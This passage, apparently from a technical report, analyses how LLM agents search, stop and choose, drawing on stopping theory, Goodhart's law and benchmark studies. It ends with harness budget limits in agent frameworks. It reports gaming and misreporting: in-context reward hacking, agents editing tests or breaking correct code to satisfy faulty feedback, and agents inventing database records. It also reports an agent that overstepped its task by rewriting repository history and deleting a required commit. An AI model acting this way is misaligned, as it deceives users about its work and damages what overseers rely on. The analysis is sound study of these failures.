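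Satisficing saves work because, as Simon notes, the seller never has to estimate the cost of obtaining more information. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ variations, but he could choose a move after examining fewer than 100.

Weitzman's rule for identical boxes also accepts the first option above a threshold, so in practice the two approaches differ mainly in where the threshold comes from. A satisficer can choose badly, as the agent that holds out for 98 does. In the hotel example, an agent with threshold $t$ has an expected net value of

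$$V(t) = \frac{100+t}{2} - \frac{200}{100-t}.$$

The first term is the average score of the accepted hotel, and the second is the points lost to searching for it. The best threshold, 80, gives a net value of 80. Setting it 18 points too low, at 62, reduces the net value to about 76, while setting it 18 points too high, at 98, reduces it to −1. So a developer who is unsure of the right threshold should usually err on the low side. The exact figures depend on the scores being uniformly distributed, but the points lost to searching always rise steeply as the threshold nears the score of the best option.

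Simon also notes that his procedure doesn't guarantee a satisfactory option exists. If no hotel in town reaches the threshold, a strict satisficer searches for as long as the agent that assumes searching takes no time or effort. Either the agent has to lower its standard or the harness has to stop the run.

### What a ceiling does to the result

Suppose the harness allows ten searches, after which the agent takes the best hotel it has seen. The agent that stops early only for a score of at least 98 finds such a hotel in 18% of runs. In the other runs it takes the best of the ten, which scores about 89 on average. Across all runs, the hotels it takes average 90.9 points and searching subtracts 18.3, so the limit raises its net value from −1 to about 73. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

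| Ceiling on searches | Stops at 80 | Holds out for 98 | Never stops by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | −1.0 | Falls without limit |
| 20 | 80.0 | 62.0 | 55.2 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 72.6 | 70.9 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| 2 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 62.7 |

A ceiling on searches limits the loss from a bad stopping rule but lowers the score of an agent with a good one. The reduction is small if the ceiling is generous. A ceiling of ten is twice what the ideal searcher needs on average, and it lowers that agent's score by less than a point. With a ceiling of two, all three agents end up at about 63, because the ceiling leaves almost nothing to the agent's own judgement. The ideal searcher can't recover the lost 17 points by changing its threshold, since 80 remains the best threshold for identical boxes however few are left.

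An agent that holds out for a hotel scoring 98 reaches no more than about 74 under any ceiling. To close the remaining gap of six points, it has to recognise a hotel that is good enough and stop there. A counter can't do this because it tracks only how many hotels the agent has seen. The best of ten hotels scores about 91 on average, but the best in a given run may score higher or lower.

A ceiling can also change which option the agent should examine first. Weitzman describes a company that may develop either of two technologies. Alpha alone has an expected value of 55.5. Omega alone has an expected value of 19.7, but offers a one-in-five chance of a very large saving. If the company can develop both in turn, it should start with omega, because it can fall back on alpha if omega fails. The expected value is then 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If it can develop only one,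 it should choose alpha. An agent that doesn't know about its ceiling may use its only search on the riskier option.

### Where agents depart from the model

The hotel agent doesn't know the distribution of scores, so if its first three hotels score about 60, it can't tell whether the town has nothing better or the sample was unlucky. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that a reservation price remains optimal for a large class of ways to learn the distribution during the search. But *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), which applies the search model to repeated answers from one language model, notes that no single policy can stay within a fixed distance of the ideal for every possible distribution. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) drops the assumption of a known distribution and chooses the search rule with the smallest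 worst-case regret, measured against an oracle that knows all the rewards.

Search results are also correlated. A second booking site lists many of the same hotels as the first, and a rephrased query may return only hotels the agent has already seen. An agent that treats each search as independent will overestimate the gain from the next one. Weitzman's rule assumes that rewards are independent. He expected the best strategy to be very complicated when they are not, because opening one box changes what Pandora should believe about the others.

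Options can disappear while the agent compares them, as when hotel rooms sell out during a search. In *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026), boxes can no longer be opened after a certain round, and Weitzman's order can then do arbitrarily badly. It may open a box with a slightly higher reservation price first and miss a far more reliable one that was about to expire.

The cost $c$ should include the user's time, yet a typical harness records only tokens and fees. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, estimated the full cost of a run by adding a charge for waiting:

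$$C_{\text{full}} = C_{\text{API}} + \frac{w\,N_{\text{out}}}{3600\,r}.$$

Here $C_{\text{API}}$ is the bill for the model, $N_{\text{out}}$ the number of tokens it generates, $r$ its speed in tokens per second and $w$ the mean US hourly wage, $33.54. At that wage, a two-minute search costs the waiting user about $1.12. When GPT-5.6-terra worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting in the comparison. This estimate of the waiting cost is high for a user who does something else in the meantime, but zero is clearly too low for one who is watching the screen.

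Finally, Pandora sees exactly what is in an open box, whereas an agent has to guess from reviews how well a hotel suits the user. It may stop too early if it is overconfident in its guess, or keep checking for too long if it is underconfident. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that even small language models could weigh costs against uncertainty in a toy version of Pandora's problem where they knew the probabilities, but that models struggled to do so in realistic tasks.

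### Searching for answers that do not exist

Some questions have no answer to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,188 questions and tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on it, with and without a search tool. Half of the questions were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. The right response to these is to abstain, which includes saying that nobody knows or asking for missing information.

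In Weitzman's formula for a search that either succeeds or fails, the reservation price is $z = R - c/p$, where $R$ is the value of success, $p$ is its probability and $c$ is the cost of searching. With a reward of 100 and a cost of 2, searching isn't worthwhile once $p$ falls below 2%. For an unanswerable question $p$ is zero, so the agent shouldn't search at all. But an empty result looks the same whether the answer doesn't exist or the query was poor.

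Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average. For most models, searching helped on answerable questions far more than it hurt on unanswerable ones. The waste is easier to see in the cost of searching.

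To measure it, Xie and colleagues defined tokens per correctness. For question $q$, let $g_q$ be the tokens the model generates, $x_q$ the tokens it reads and $s_q$ the number of searches. Then

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}.$$

When the maximum number of search turns for OpenAI's o4-mini was raised from 0 to 19, accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at about seven and then levelled off. Abstention became less accurate with more searches, and the average cost per correct response rose throughout. A user who badly needs the answer might still gladly pay for a sixth search, but searches beyond about the seventh did not improve accuracy, so a limit of seven would have made very little difference to this model's accuracy on these questions.

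Whether models abstained from answering unanswerable questions depended heavily on what their searches returned. They abstained about 90% of the time or more when every relevant document they retrieved indicated that the question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when all of those documents appeared to support some answer. Only 13–22% of the documents they retrieved indicated that a question had no answer, presumably because people seldom write pages about what nobody knows.

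Telling six models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% on average and cut tokens per correct response by about a quarter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. This seems a good trade for an assistant that handles many impossible requests, though half the requests in this test were impossible and the real share is probably well below that.

### More reasoning and more steps

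An agent can also spend too long thinking and checking without running any extra searches. Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Sun and colleagues varied this setting for eight models from 2026 and looked at the tasks each model solved at every setting, where more effort could not have added a success. On Terminal-Bench, these tasks cost about three times as much at extra high effort as at low with Claude Sonnet 5, and about two and a half times as much with GPT-5.6-sol. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and its runs grew from 14.7 model calls to 28.4.

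Much of the extra work was verification. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both ends of the effort scale, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. Checks that found nothing may still have been worth making, because the agent didn't know that its solution was correct. Extra work can also do damage. GLM-5.2 passed a repository clean-up task at lower effort but failed it at maximum effort, where it checked more but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the task required.

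It is much less certain that more reasoning makes agents worse overall. At extra high effort, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight Terminal-Bench tasks that it had solved at high effort, and solved five that it had failed. But Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and when they ran another set of tasks four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Those comparisons used Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, which newer models have replaced.

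Several results from 2026 point the other way:

| Test | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OccuBench* (2026), professional tasks | GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 82.2% |
| OccuBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| *MBABench-2.0* (2026), financial spreadsheets | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.9 points | 90.1 points |
| *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), runs of five tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.4 tasks solved | 5.0 tasks solved |

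More reasoning often helps, especially if the agent would otherwise fail, but it doesn't necessarily make the search efficient. In ScrambleToolBench, it reduced failed searches, but the results didn't show that either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 5 had found the more efficient route available. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that more effort clearly increased the resources two agents used but improved performance only on some measures.

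Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money, because an agent that thinks too little before each step may need many more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

Sun and colleagues tested a procedure they call naïve laddering, in which the agent first runs at its lowest effort and tries again at its highest only if the result fails a check. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench was 83.0% with this procedure, compared with 76.1% when it always used the highest effort, and the cost was 8.7% lower. Part of the improvement must come from having a second attempt. The procedure also depends on an external check of whether the result is correct. Software often comes with such tests, but no similar test can confirm that a hotel is the right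 one before the user stays there.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen also take more steps than people do. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) recorded the best human route through each of 369 desktop tasks and compared 16 agents with those routes. According to *UI-CUBE* (2025), leading agents in that comparison took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. In UI-CUBE's own tests, agents such as Claude Computer Use 4.0 took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

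These agents are now old. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that developers of several newer models report above-human success on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the same desktop tasks. But more successful agents can still take surplus steps. In *ComponentBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash completed 95.2% of tasks when it worked through a browser tool, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed. The lower figure may overstate the agent's efficiency, since one of its steps could combine up to four actions.

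Surplus steps measure unnecessary checking less precisely than excess searches do, because they also include wrong clicks and detours. The curated route used as the baseline also leaves out the exploring that a person new to the program would have to do. Taking few steps doesn't guarantee speed, either. Even the fastest setup in ComponentBench took 3.7 times as long as a person.

### More options and worse choices

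Agents can also stop too soon. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which one group of agents shops for customers and another sells for businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The shopping agent searches, messages restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. If $V$ is the value of a suitable meal to the customer and $P$ the price, the customer's utility is

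$$U = V F - P,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The agents had instructions to find the lowest price among businesses that met all requirements.

With 100 customers and 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Total customer utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. An ideal searcher could not lose utility this way, since it can ignore any option not worth examining. The agents must have chosen worse when they had more options. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 was running at its weakest setting, so the size of the effect may be different for current agents.

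Bansal and colleagues suspect that two weaknesses combine: a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose messages fill the history, and agents tend to accept the first offer that arrives, which is then more likely to be a poor one. In a separate test, agents accepted the first of three offers 60–100% of the time and the third hardly ever. GPT-4.1, the least biased model, took the first offer from contractors in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. By contrast, the order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models.

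Bansal and colleagues describe this behaviour as satisficing. If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first. But these agents were told to find the lowest price, and the other replies were already on their way. Waiting for them had almost no downside, so $c$ was close to zero and the threshold for stopping should have been close to the best possible offer.

A maximum number of searches doesn't help an agent that stops long before reaching it. A harness could instead require a minimum, for instance by blocking payment until three offers have arrived. The agent would then have offers to compare, but it might still compare them badly. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted every business on its list, however long the list was, but contacting more businesses did not bring its customers better results.

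## How agents optimise the wrong criterion

An agent can look at every option and still choose badly if it ranks them by the wrong measure. In the hotel example, the agent has to turn the request for a quiet room near the meeting into a ranking, and that ranking can leave out part of what the user wants.

### From a request to a ranking

Suppose the search leaves three candidates:

| Hotel | Price per night | Journey to the meeting | Other details |
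|---|---|---|---|
| A | £190 | 5 minutes | Quiet |
| B | £150 | 15 minutes | On a main road |
| C | £119 | 50 minutes | Non-refundable |

The search tool returns a price for every hotel, so the agent can sort by price at once. To judge noise, the agent has to fetch each hotel's reviews with a separate tool call and then decide whether "lively area" means the hotel is noisy. Journey times may need a map tool that the harness doesn't offer. A planner that ranks hotels by what its tools return will tend to use price, and perhaps the average guest rating, and leave out the rest.

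If the agent minimises price, it picks C, which saves £71 a night compared with A. But the user then travels an extra 90 minutes a day and could lose £357 if the meeting moves to another week. If the agent instead treats £200 as a cap and ranks by distance and quiet, it picks A, because all three hotels are within the cap and A is both the nearest and the only quiet one.

A weighted score may look like a safe compromise, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent adds a charge for travel to the price. If $p$ is the price, $m$ the journey in minutes each way and $v$ the value of an hour of the user's time in pounds, one night costs

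$$p + v\,\frac{2m}{60}.$$

C is cheapest if $v$ is below about £27, B if it is between £27 and £120, and A only above £120. Most plausible values of $v$ therefore lead to the wrong hotel. The formula also still rewards savings below £200, which the user never asked for, and leaves out noise.

In programming, the convenient measure is usually the number of tests the code passes. *SpecBench* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly revise code to improve its score. In part of the study, the visible score comes from a limited set of public test cases and the real score from a full private set. *SpecBench* counts a run as reward hacking, or gaming the measure, if the visible score improves and the real one doesn't, so failures can be counted without any claim about what the agent intended. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example from office work, in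 which an agent sends spam because its measure is the number of email responses.

### What happens when an agent selects on a proxy

Even an honest proxy criterion contains errors, and choosing the option with the best reading also favours options with lucky errors. Let $V$ be a hotel's true value to the user, $E$ the error and $P = V + E$ the proxy that the agent sees. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then half of any reading is error on average:

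$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P = p] = \frac{p}{2}.$$

Let $m_n$ be the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. Since $P$ has variance 2, the hotel with the highest reading among $n$ has an average reading of $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$ and an average value of half that. These averages are 2.18 and 1.09 for ten hotels, and 3.55 and 1.77 for a hundred. Under these assumptions, comparing more hotels always raises the average value of the one chosen, although the gap between reading and value also grows, so the user may be more disappointed.

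Searching more options for the best proxy score harms the user when options that score well tend to be worse in a way the agent neglects. Cheap hotels, for example, are often far away or noisy. Suppose that, among hotels within the price cap, cheapness and suitability are both standard normal with a correlation of −0.5, so each extra unit of cheapness lowers suitability by half a unit on average. Average suitability then falls from 0 for a hotel picked at random to −0.77 for the cheapest of ten and −1.25 for the cheapest of a hundred.

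A proxy can also work well up to a point and then fail. Suppose the agent uses the honest proxy again, but one listing in a hundred has a fake rating that always puts it on top, and these listings are worth 0 on average. An agent comparing ten hotels will probably not encounter a fake, but an agent comparing a hundred will pick one in 63% of searches.

| Hotels compared | Reading of the honest proxy | True value, honest proxy | True value, one fake in 100 | True value, choosing by price |
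|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.98 | −0.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 | −1.62 |

With occasional fakes, the average value peaks at about 1.08 when the agent compares a little over twenty hotels, then falls even though the agent keeps finding hotels with better readings. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that optimising a proxy while a model generates its answers often makes worse performance inevitable. Whether performance gets worse depends on how the proxy goes wrong, and in the honest case above it never does.

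These effects are forms of Goodhart's law, which Strathern put in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four kinds for a single optimising agent, taken from his earlier work with Garrabrant:

- Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure, as with the honest proxy above.
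- In extremal model insufficiency, the measure omits factors that dominate once optimisation has gone far enough. Distance hardly matters among hotels in the centre, but it may decide everything among the cheapest hotels in the region.
- In extremal regime change, optimisation leads to conditions under which the old relationship no longer holds. Below some price, the listings may be beds in shared dormitories rather than cheaper hotel rooms.
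- Causal failure occurs when the agent acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. An agent that edits the tests can make them pass without repairing the program.

The fake ratings are an example of adversarial Goodhart, in which another party exploits its knowledge of what the agent optimises. Manheim also describes a toy model in which a metric tracks the goal up to a threshold, beyond which raising the metric harms the goal. No single agent in that model can pass the threshold, but several can pass it together without any of them expecting to.

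### How the agent cycle adds pressure

Training can create optimisation pressure, but an agent can also start to exploit a measure during a run. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that a model's outputs can adapt to feedback in its context while its parameters stay fixed. The agent learns from each observation how well its last action worked, and its next action can push further in the same direction.

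In 2024, Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking. *LCO* (2026), which builds on their work, distinguishes two forms of optimisation. In output refinement, the agent adapts its responses to feedback. For example, an agent asking a hotel for a discount might make each message more insistent, until one contains a false claim about a rival offer. In policy refinement, the agent changes its strategy. If the booking tool rejects every refundable room as too expensive, the agent might start looking for non-refundable ones.

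*LCO* defines the problem by comparing two scores over a run. Let $u$ be the user's request and $\tau_t$ the actions and observations up to step $t$. People could rate the run so far for helpfulness, $R_h$, and for safety, $R_s$. In-context reward hacking occurs when

$$R_h(u, \tau_t) > R_h(u, \tau_1) \quad \text{but} \quad R_s(u, \tau_t) < R_s(u, \tau_1).$$

By one definition, an agent is optimising the wrong criterion if it has become more helpful but less safe since its first step. Meeting this definition doesn't show that optimisation caused the change, because an agent that made more progress and also committed an unrelated blunder would meet both conditions. To show that feedback was the cause, an experimenter would need to compare runs with and without it.

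*COBALT* (2026) tests a simple version of this problem in programming. Some of the tests are wrong, and the agent can change only its own code. When a model has written a correct program but gets feedback that it fails, it has to either defend its solution or break it to satisfy the test. *COBALT* reports that even the latest models were sensitive to incorrect feedback and showed a considerable number of in-context reward hacking behaviours. Adding examples with faulty feedback to the training data reduced some of these behaviours.

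A failed test is normally good evidence that the program is wrong, or that the user wants something different from what the written task states. A model in this position may therefore be responding reasonably to bad information when it changes the program, rather than gaming the test. Either way, the user ends up with an incorrect program in place of a correct one, and the score improves.

The pressure is easier to identify when a program explicitly selects for the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote an agent's instructions and used a second language model to judge the results. The agent had correctly flagged missing tax clauses, but an inverted label made these warnings look like false alarms. The loop removed the tax-compliance rules, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its task. In another case, a bug in the code that read the judge's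 output led the loop to choose a gutted set of instructions over every legitimate alternative.

A person who read a single faulty score might have noticed that it looked odd, but each change in the loop was based on such scores, so the changes all went in the wrong direction. This optimisation took place across many versions of an agent rather than within one run. An agent that revises its plan after every observation could make the same mistake on a smaller scale, with price as the criterion instead of the judge's score.

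### What shopping agents respond to

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to test what determines an agent's purchase when the user leaves the criteria open. The agent saw a page with eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. It was told that the customer had no particular requirements and that it should use its best judgement. The shop covered eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

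Allouah and colleagues first checked that the agents could follow clear instructions. They asked for a product within a budget, of a given colour or of a given brand, and made sure only one product qualified. The newest models in the test, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no errors, so they would probably have kept to the hotel user's £200 limit.

The agents did worse when they had to notice a small advantage on their own. In one test, all products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 missed it in about 9% of trials. With a 1% discount, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in more than 63%. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4o in 71.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. The agents made fewer errors when the differences in price or rating were larger.

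For the main experiment, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 pages per category. They shuffled the products, assigned labels at random and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because they set these features at random, differences in the agents' choices show what the features caused. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product $j$ has a score $U_j$ and the agent picks it with probability

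$$\Pr(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

The score adds the effects of position, labels, rating, and the logarithms of price and number of reviews to a constant for each product. The table shows how each change affects a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The row for a lower price follows from the published price coefficients.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
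|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

On average, these agents were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers, and none of them simply bought the cheapest product. They gave more weight to ratings and to the shop's own recommendation, either of which may be a reasonable guide when the customer hasn't stated a preference.

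A preference for certain positions is harder to defend, because a product's position doesn't make it more useful to the customer. All three models preferred the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third place of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the third and fourth. In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents likewise favoured the first offer to arrive.

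The coefficients convert position into money. If $\beta_{\text{row}}$ is the effect of the top row and $\beta_{\text{price}}$ that of the logarithm of price, a seller who moves up a row can multiply the price by

$$e^{\beta_{\text{row}}/|\beta_{\text{price}}|}$$

without becoming less likely to make the sale. For Claude Sonnet 4, that is $e^{1.224/1.623} \approx 2.1$, so the top row was worth slightly more than a doubling of the price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was worth only 17%.

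If Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients applied to hotels, the model would be about 2.1 times as likely to choose C as A when the two differed only in price. If the booking site then showed A in the top row and C directly below it, the model would be about 1.6 times as likely to choose A as C. An agent could pick the right hotel because of the page layout, then pick the wrong one after the site rearranged its results. These figures come from household goods, so they only illustrate how such preferences combine.

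Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. Also telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained. The bias persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page, so it doesn't come from how they read images. Stating a preference therefore changes what an agent optimises, but doesn't remove every unwanted influence.

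Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues gave another agent the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description to attract AI buyers, without inventing features. After one rewrite, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only a quarter of the individual rewrites had a statistically significant effect, but some of those effects were large, including a gain of 21.8 points for one mousepad. This is a mild form of adversarial Goodhart, since the product was unchanged.

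The exact biases in the table are a poor guide to current agents, because newer models have replaced all the ones listed and a single update can change a model's preferences. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from preview to official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one.

### Runaway numbers in long balancing tasks

An agent that starts with the right criteria may also lose some of them over a long run. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple 100-step tasks. Each model attempted every task ten times. It saw the rules, its full history and its latest rewards, and had to answer with one or two numbers.

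In one task, the model had to keep a quantity $H$ close to a target in spite of random changes:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + \Delta_t.$$

$a_t$ is the non-negative amount the model adds, and $\Delta_t$ is a small random change. The model earned a reward of $a_t$ for consuming, but whenever $H$ was more than 10 from the target, it received a penalty of ten times the distance. Both models mostly succeeded at this task, but they began to have trouble when they had to control two such quantities at once, even though the quantities were independent.

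In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second quantity after it was already too high, and that quantity finished 227 above its target. In another run, the model began at step 31 to raise its requests by five units at a time, starting from 15, and continued to the end with occasional interruptions. At step 99 it asked for 325 units, and the second quantity was 10,984 above its target.

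In a different task, the model divided up to ten units per step between two stocks. The reward for each stock grew with the logarithm of its size, so adding to a small stock increased the reward more, and imbalance carried a separate penalty. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku made mixed choices at first but put all ten units into the first stock from the eleventh step onwards. The first stock ended at 1,076 and the second at 154. A hint about the need for balance improved performance, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still settled on one stock after five steps.

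Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these patterns to a runaway optimiser, a system that maximises one quantity at the expense of everything else. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta go further. They argue that the failures were structured and began long before the context was full, so the models had not just lost context or become incoherent. Their hypotheses include that models fall back on unlimited maximisation when uncertain, and that training adds different rewards together in a way that makes it acceptable to neglect one of them.

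The rewards in these runs fit poorly with the idea of an agent that maximises reward, because even a model that pursued total reward clumsily would have had good reason to stop. Under the task's rules, the request for 325 units earned 325 points but incurred a penalty of 109,840. In the final step of the run with two stocks, ten more units earned 0.94 points in the first stock but would have earned 6.3 in the second. The imbalance penalty in that step was 460.

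The model's requests rose in steps of five (15, 20, 25, 30), which looks much more like continuing a pattern in its own history than maximising consumption alone. Nothing in the two-quantity task capped the request, so a model maximising consumption could have asked for a million units at once. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also list this explanation, which they call self-imitation drift. It resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in running totals.

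The tasks didn't require the history, so a useful test would be to remove the model's past actions from the prompt. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause. If it remained, that would support the hypothesis that models default to maximising. *BioBlue* reports no overall failure rates, and its tasks gave the models no room to reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reasoned first, so current agents may be much less prone to this.

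### Answers to a different question

An agent that cannot solve its task sometimes solves a similar one instead. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by three models: Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The tasks involved files, tables and databases, and each model attempted each task 30 times. He identifies four recurrent failures, one of which is over-helpfulness, where a model replaces something missing with a plausible alternative. For example, if the hotel the user named is full, a travel-booking agent might book one with a similar name.

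Granite 4 Small sometimes answered a different question from the one it was given. One task was to answer a question about orders above a certain amount in a particular region. In some failed runs, the model had trouble finding the right column, dropped the condition on the region and reported a figure for all regions. In a harder version, it sometimes compared the threshold with the order's ID instead of its amount. It also guessed that a region would appear in the database as "SW", found no matching orders and accepted zero as the answer.

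In another task, the model had to analyse four data files. It usually began with the wrong tool, and in some runs it created database tables, filled them with a few invented records and calculated its answer from those. Every later step could then run without an error message, but the answer was wrong because the invented records had nothing to do with the user's files.

These agents finished with a well-formed result, so they would have passed a check on whether they had produced an answer. But the substitutes don't seem to reflect a competing goal. Granite 4 Small succeeded in 13 of 30 runs on the basic database task. When instructed to inspect the database structure first, it succeeded in 30 of 30. The model had been guessing at information it could have looked up. If it had preferred to answer an easier question, the instruction would probably not have helped so much.

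### Error, imitation or pursuit of a goal

If an agent books hotel C, a single run can't show whether it was pursuing a low price or had forgotten that the user wanted to be near the meeting. Forgetting is a plausible cause in long runs. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their context grows, found that models missed explicit constraints more often in longer contexts. In one case, an agent read a list of 100 products, none of which met the requirements, mistook it for the whole catalogue and concluded that no suitable product existed.

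Error also explains much of the other evidence. Allouah and colleagues' agents missed small discounts but noticed larger ones, as careless shoppers would. Roig's agents improved with better instructions. In the balancing tasks, imitation explains the details better than a desire for more of anything does. The clearest case of real optimisation is the loop that deleted the tax rules, where a program around the model kept whichever instructions scored best.

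Agents can also optimise the wrong criterion themselves. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritise price, their choices became more sensitive to it, so a criterion in the prompt does affect what an agent selects. If a planner misinterprets a request and writes "find the cheapest hotel" at the top of its plan, the agent that carries out the plan may competently optimise for price, even though that is the wrong criterion.

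The causes call for different remedies. An agent that has forgotten a condition may only need to see it again, while one that copies its recent steps may need fewer of them in its history. Neither change would help an agent whose plan has the wrong objective. That agent needs a different objective, perhaps after asking the user, or a program that turns the neglected wishes into conditions and checks them before the agent books.

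A developer could test for optimisation by offering the same agent ten hotels in some runs and a hundred in others. If the agent selects on price, the hotels it books from the longer list should be cheaper and have longer journey times. If it makes unrelated mistakes, the journey times may vary more with the longer list but should not be consistently longer. The developer would have to keep the amount of text equal, for example by adding irrelevant material to the shorter list, because extra text could also make the agent forget the meeting.

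## Hard limits in the code that runs the agent

A budget ceiling stops an agent at the same point whether it is stuck, too thorough or working towards the wrong criterion, because the harness only compares a count with a limit. How useful the ceiling is depends on what the harness counts, where in the code it checks the count and what happens to the run afterwards. The common frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made harness code, differ on all three.

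### Rounds, turns and super-steps

The LangChain framework has a setting, `max_iterations`, that caps the number of rounds in its agent cycle. As Hou and colleagues note, the company behind LangChain warns developers that switching off this cap may cause infinite loops.

The same company's LangGraph represents an agent as a graph in which each node is a function, such as a call to the model, and the edges determine which node runs next. Its recursion limit caps the number of super-steps. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, nodes that run one after another use separate super-steps, while nodes that run in parallel share one. In a simple graph with one node for the model and one for the tools, each round with a tool call therefore takes two super-steps and the final answer takes one. The good hotel run, with four rounds of tool calls and a closing message, would take nine.

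The OpenAI Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, limits the number of turns. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one call to the model, including any tool calls that follow from it. If the model requests reviews of twelve hotels at once, all twelve look-ups count as one turn.

| Framework and setting | What it counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for Python, `recursion_limit` | Super-steps | 10,007 | `GraphRecursionError` |
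| LangGraph for JavaScript, `recursionLimit` | Super-steps | 25 | `GraphRecursionError` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for JavaScript, `maxTurns` | Calls to the model | 10 | `MaxTurnsExceededError` |

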